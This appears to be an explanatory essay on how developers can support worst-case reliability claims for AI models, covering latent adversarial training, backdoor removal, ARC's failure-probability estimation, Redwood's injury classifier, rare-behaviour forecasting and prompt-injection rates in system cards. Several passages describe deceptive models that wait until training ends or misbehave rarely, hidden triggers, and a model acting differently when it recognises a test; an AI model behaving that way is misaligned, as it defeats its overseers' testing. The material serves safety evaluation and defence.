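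Even with an honest overseer, the method depends on demanding conditions. The overseer's low risk estimates must be correct. When the model is dangerous, the adversary must be able to find, without too much effort, a description that convinces the overseer of the danger. Training must also be able to reach a model that the overseer can confidently approve. Relaxed adversarial training therefore still involves a search, but for descriptions, and it relies on inspection tools that work even when the model is trying to mislead them. Hubinger presented it as a research agenda, and the RSA-2048 example shows only what the method could achieve if such tools existed.

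### Attacking internal activations

Latent adversarial training is much easier to run. As a model processes an input, each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. The adversary changes these numbers directly and leaves the input alone. If f is the part of the model before the chosen layer and g the part after it, the objective is:

minimise over the parameters: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

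This method differs from ordinary adversarial training only in applying the change δ after f instead of before it. Because activations are continuous, PGD works here even for language models, whose inputs are discrete tokens.

In the RSA-2048 example, a model that checks for the factors has to pass the result to its later layers as some pattern of activations. An adversary who can edit activations can switch this pattern on without knowing the factors, and training can then correct the behaviour that follows. This works only if the adversary edits a layer after the check and the change needed fits within ε.

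Researchers had used latent adversarial training since at least 2018 to protect image classifiers against small pixel changes. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied it to failures that developers have not found. They planted eight backdoors in each of two classifiers, then trained the models further with different methods on clean data that contained no backdoor triggers. They measured how well each method removed the backdoors and protected against unfamiliar attacks.

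On ImageNet, for any level of accuracy on unmodified images, latent training produced the models most robust to 18 unfamiliar attacks and to the triggers. Ordinary adversarial training against small pixel changes often made the classifier less robust to the unfamiliar attacks.

The evidence from text is weaker. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of injuries and tested it on examples that people had written to fool it. Latent training did best when accuracy and robustness were roughly balanced, but not at every trade-off between the two. The rival method changed the vectors that represent tokens, so the experiment did not compare latent training with a method that searches over actual text, such as GCG. Casper and colleagues also picked the layer to attack after preliminary trials, a choice that doesn't arise in ordinary adversarial training.

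In some experiments with the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, both latent and ordinary adversarial training made a planted backdoor easier to trigger. Neither method used examples of the trigger. A developer who can't test for a hidden trigger would have no direct way to notice this effect.

The main objection to the method is that some internal states correspond to no possible input. For example, a model might have one input x, two units p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), and a score of 1 − 10 · min(p, q). At most one unit can be positive, so the score is 1 for every input. But an adversary that starts from x = 0 and raises both units by 0.2 gets a score of −1. Training would then change the model to correct a failure that can't occur, possibly worsening its ordinary performance.

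Casper and colleagues think the method is powerful because the adversary can reach such states, which lets it trigger failures even when nobody can find the inputs that cause them. Interval bounds similarly include combinations of unit values that no single input produces, but they cover every combination in the box, whereas latent training only searches for bad ones. Even if the loss under a latent attack is low, PGD may have missed the worst state, or a real input may be able to produce a state outside the range the attack covered.

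### Calculating the probability of failure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically without having any example of a failure. It would derive the probability from the model's weights and a description of its inputs, rather than extrapolate from test results.

This could take much less computation than sampling. Suppose a model adds up 100 independent inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, and fails if the total exceeds 60. The total is also normal, with a standard deviation of 10, so a failure is a six-standard-deviation event with a probability of about one in a billion. To support a bound that low from sampling, a tester would need about three billion runs without a failure, by the 3/n rule.

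The calculation is harder when the model has ReLU units. If each input first passes through a ReLU, the total has a mean of 39.9 and a standard deviation of 5.8. Suppose the model now fails above 75, again about six standard deviations above the mean. Treating the total as normal gives a failure probability of about one in a billion. The true probability is about fifty times higher, because the ReLU makes large positive values more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

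ARC's method for networks of this kind therefore tracks more than the mean and variance. It uses cumulants, a series of numbers that also describe features such as skew, and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. For multilayer perceptrons, the simplest deep networks, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output over normally distributed inputs more efficiently than random sampling. Its error guarantee holds on average over random weights. ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator at least as good as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

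In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers describes the approach as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The example is estimating what share of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Numbers that do are scored +1 and the others −1. If 1,000 checked numbers have a total score of 40, sampling would estimate the average score as 0.04. ARC's estimator treats the unchecked numbers as balancing out unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so it divides 40 by 2^30 and gets almost exactly zero.

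This caution is aimed at deceptive models, whose behaviour in tests is meant to mislead. But the assumption that unexamined parts balance out will often be wrong for a trained network, because training gives the weights a lot of structure. ARC plans to detect this structure as it forms during training and pass it to the estimator as advice. Waiting until training is over might be too late, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

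This step is still largely unsolved. The same researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case, and that continued failure to find good simple examples would be a serious warning sign. ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs. It is willing to use samples to learn what users tend to ask, because users' questions, unlike the model, have not been optimised to look safe. A related plan to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons has not yet led to a precise conjecture.

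Even if the estimator worked, an attacker could still choose inputs that are very rare in the assumed distribution, as with other average-case methods. ARC also intends to train models to reduce the estimated risk, which could favour models whose risk the estimator understates. Unlike a certificate, the estimator would have no guarantee against this, so it would have to stay accurate on models trained to lower its estimates.

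## What a claim of worst-case reliability can rest on

No method can yet prove that a large language model is reliable in the worst case or give a trusted estimate of its risk. Developers who want to call such a model reliable have to argue from searches that found few failures or none.

### Why a low average is not enough

Christiano wants worst-case guarantees because a powerful system could quickly do irreversible damage. A low failure rate in training doesn't rule this out, because the system may later encounter unfamiliar conditions, or still fail on rare occasions under familiar ones.

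He illustrated the limits of testing by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching would find about 24 failures, and a thousand times as much searching would find only about ten more. A model is used in far more situations than any test can include, so some of the remaining failures would appear after release.

A critic of Christiano's proposals thought that an adversary with enough information about the model might find every failure, but that developers would struggle to know whether it had found them all. Christiano replied that formally verifying a property might add little overhead if the property is easy to satisfy, and he hoped that avoiding deliberate harm would be. The critic's objection still applies to a model without a proof, since a developer who has removed every failure may have no better evidence of reliability than one who has missed some.

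### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to build a system that would never add an injury to a story. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and a classifier rejected proposals in which somebody got hurt. The system failed if the classifier let through a sentence that added an injury. Attackers could write any text they liked, and people had to judge whether it described an injury.

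The group, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trained the classifier against three kinds of adversary. Contractors first wrote examples by hand, watching the classifier's score as they edited. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful examples. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The three rounds supplied about 18,900 of the final classifier's 166,210 training examples.

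The table gives the average number of minutes contractors needed to find a failure, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Without the tool, the time rose by a factor of 2.2 (interval 1.5 to 3.5). Ziegler and colleagues call this a tripling in the conference abstract.

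The failure rate on ordinary stories didn't change. Among 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Both missed so few because a strict threshold rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. The threshold discarded a quarter of the harmless sentences, but raters liked the accepted continuations about as much as unfiltered ones.

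Examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of the remaining failures had been there from the start, and three rounds of training had not removed them.

Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in his interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The group had hoped for far higher reliability and expected that other kinds of attack would still work. It later said its first announcement had been too positive. One of its researchers had needed only about 40 minutes with the tool to write a passage describing a blatant injury that the final classifier accepted.

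The group also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, which would explain much of the gain without any wider robustness. But the group didn't take the experiment as proof that adversarial training fails, because the classifier was small, most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, and the classifier had been updated only once while the group was collecting examples with the tool.

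### What minutes to failure measure

The 26 minutes are a work factor, meaning the effort a particular kind of attacker needs. A failure rate is how often the classifier errs on inputs from a particular source. The experiment clearly shows that the two are different, because training doubled the work factor without changing the measured failure rate.

The group estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by labelling random examples would cost about $10,000, while a contractor using the tool could find one for about $8. Someone who knew only the failure rate would therefore have badly overestimated the cost of an attack.

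The effort needed to attack a model can fall even when the model stays the same. Attackers without the tool needed 20 minutes against the original classifier, and attackers with it needed 26 minutes against the trained one, so the tool cancelled most of the benefit of training.

If failures turn up at a constant rate, doubling the time needed to find one cuts an attacker's chance of success by less than half. An attacker with the tool and one hour would succeed 99% of the time against the original classifier and 90% against the trained one. Training would make more difference against an attacker who gives up after five minutes, whose chance would fall from 32% to 17%.

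Ziegler told Filan that the two measures loosely match two ways a deceptive model might fail. The model might wait for a clear sign that training is over, which adversarial tests are meant to imitate. Or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that the failure would probably never appear in testing but would appear in a large deployment, and rates that low need to be forecast.

### Forecasting failures that have not appeared

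A test still provides information about risk when no query produces a harmful answer. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has some probability, however small, of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses these probabilities to predict how likely the riskiest query in a much larger set is to produce one.

Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

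−log Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−k)

The method estimates c and k from the ten riskiest test queries and extends the curve to rarer ones. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% probability of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The left side of the equation, the negative natural logarithm of this probability, halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in rarity, one query in 10,000 will reach 10%, and one in 100,000 will reach 32%. A developer with 1,000 test queries might never have seen the harmful answer, yet could expect one user among 100,000 to send a query that often produces it.

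The experiments tested forecasts of the highest risk among up to 90,000 queries, based on samples of 100 to 1,000. The queries were model-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Some were very far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries.

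The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The paper acknowledges that real attackers may, in which case future queries would no longer resemble the sampled ones. It also points out that the alternative, searching directly for failures, may find inputs too strange ever to occur in use, or miss failures because it covered the wrong kind of input.

Matching the queries may not be enough if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the report on tests and safeguards that Anthropic published with the model. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for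 Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct a forecast for the effect of the awareness.

### Four claims and what would refute them

Developers can express confidence in a model in four forms, which differ in how much they risk being wrong.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would leave it standing |
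|---|---|---|
| We found no failure | Evidence that the testers did find one | Any failure found later |
| Attack A with budget B succeeds at most 5% of the time | Repeating A with budget B and succeeding clearly more often | A better attack, or A with a larger budget |
| On a fitted trend, A will succeed at most 5% of the time even with budget 100B | Running A with any budget up to 100B and exceeding 5% | A better attack |
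| No input in the threat model causes a failure (a certificate) | One allowed input that causes a failure | A failure outside the threat model |

A report that testers found no failures describes only what happened during testing, so a later failure doesn't contradict it. It tells users little unless they also know how hard the testers looked. Naming the attack and its budget lets others check the result and defines its scope. The 26 minutes contractors took to find a failure is a result of this kind.

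A budget margin, the claim based on a trend, covers more attack effort than anyone has yet tried. Anyone with enough compute can test it, and a single longer run may prove it wrong. A developer could extend the claim to every attack in a class, but a curve fitted to one attack is poor support for that.

A correct certificate can't be refuted. A counterexample would show that the proof, or the program that produced it, contains an error.

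### Testing 100 attempts and expecting 10,000

A budget margin is hard to justify in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. Strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

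Suppose the developer has only these figures, expects attackers to make 10,000 attempts, and wants to claim that they will succeed in at most 70% of cases. The table compares three types of curve that researchers have used for attack success, each fitted to the three measurements.

| Curve | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | Prediction for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | – |
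| Saturating exponential | 4.7% | 33.8% | 63.0% | 63% |
| Power law in −log(success rate) | 5.1% | 31.5% | 63.8% | 93% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 5.6% | 25.9% | 67.2% | 99% |

The saturating curve fits almost perfectly and supports the claim. But it amounts to assuming that each attempt has about a 1-in-14 chance of succeeding on 63% of cases and no chance on the other 37%. Three measurements can't establish that any case is unbreakable, and studies of repeated attempts have usually found success rates that vary widely from case to case instead. The power law allows for this variation and fits the measurements to within about two points, and it contradicts the claim.

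The developer could check the curves by fitting them to the first two measurements and predicting the third. The saturating curve then gives 61% for 100 attempts, the power law 68% and the log-odds line 84%. The measured 63% is strong evidence against the log-odds line. The other two remain plausible, but they differ by 30 percentage points at 10,000 attempts.

These data don't justify the claim. Running the attack for 1,000 attempts would help a lot, because the saturating curve still predicts 63% there, while the power law predicts 84%. A result near 84% would refute the claim, and one near 63% would make it much more credible, though a slow rise could still follow.

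A good fit up to budget B is weak support for a claim about budget 100B. Better support would come from fitting the curve to budgets up to B/100 and checking that it predicts the result at B. In this example B/100 is a single attempt, which is too little data to fit a curve. Biroli's law passed a hundredfold check of this kind, but only for random noise added to the inputs of two small models. The developer would need a similar check on the model and attack in question.

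A successful check covers only the attack it tested. If attackers are likely to invent a more efficient one, as they did against most published defences, the developer has to assume that the real margin is smaller than a hundredfold.

### What system cards report

Anthropic's system cards in 2026 have reported attack success rates by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed these rates separately for each setting, with and without extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injections never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

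These claims specify an attack and a budget, and they are much more useful than a single success rate. They also show why a result from one setting shouldn't be generalized to the whole model. But they don't include a budget margin, and the zero in the coding environment provides no trend to extrapolate from.

Readers also need to know what a percentage measures. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injections against Claude Fable 5 in coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that broke within 200 attempts, the model was very robust to this attack. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, and every scenario is equally hard, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once in a scenario 56% of the time.

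Other figures cover a single known technique. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that "in over 99% of cases" a new classifier blocks the technique that had led to US export controls on the models. This is little evidence that the classifier blocks other techniques, and even this one may get through with enough attempts.

OpenAI's reports mix several kinds of evidence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for fixed jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and for jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. It also forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on traffic from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Like the forecasts for rare queries, this forecast covers only the conditions sampled.

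Outside testing can reveal failures before release, but a test is weaker evidence when it is repeated. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening when tested with its separate biological classifiers switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the same benchmark. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout. The perfect score shows that OpenAI fixed the behaviour on those requests, but a fresh set, or an attacker who adapted to the update, would better test how far the fix extends.

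Broader statements about a model's character usually rest on finding no serious problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties" and notes that the company had rated the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents were consistent with what testers had reported earlier, but they showed that Anthropic had placed more confidence in that report than it supported.

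Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* states its conclusions as likelihoods. It calls unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely", partly because of experience with earlier models and with deliberately flawed training. One limitation it lists is that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Hidden triggers produce this kind of misalignment.

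A judgement of likelihood is also hard to refute unless the developer says in advance what result would change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's tests of biological capability. Scores rose again, and the company concluded that the model remained below its next risk threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold. Before testing a model against attacks, developers could publish the success rate and attack budget at which they would withhold it.
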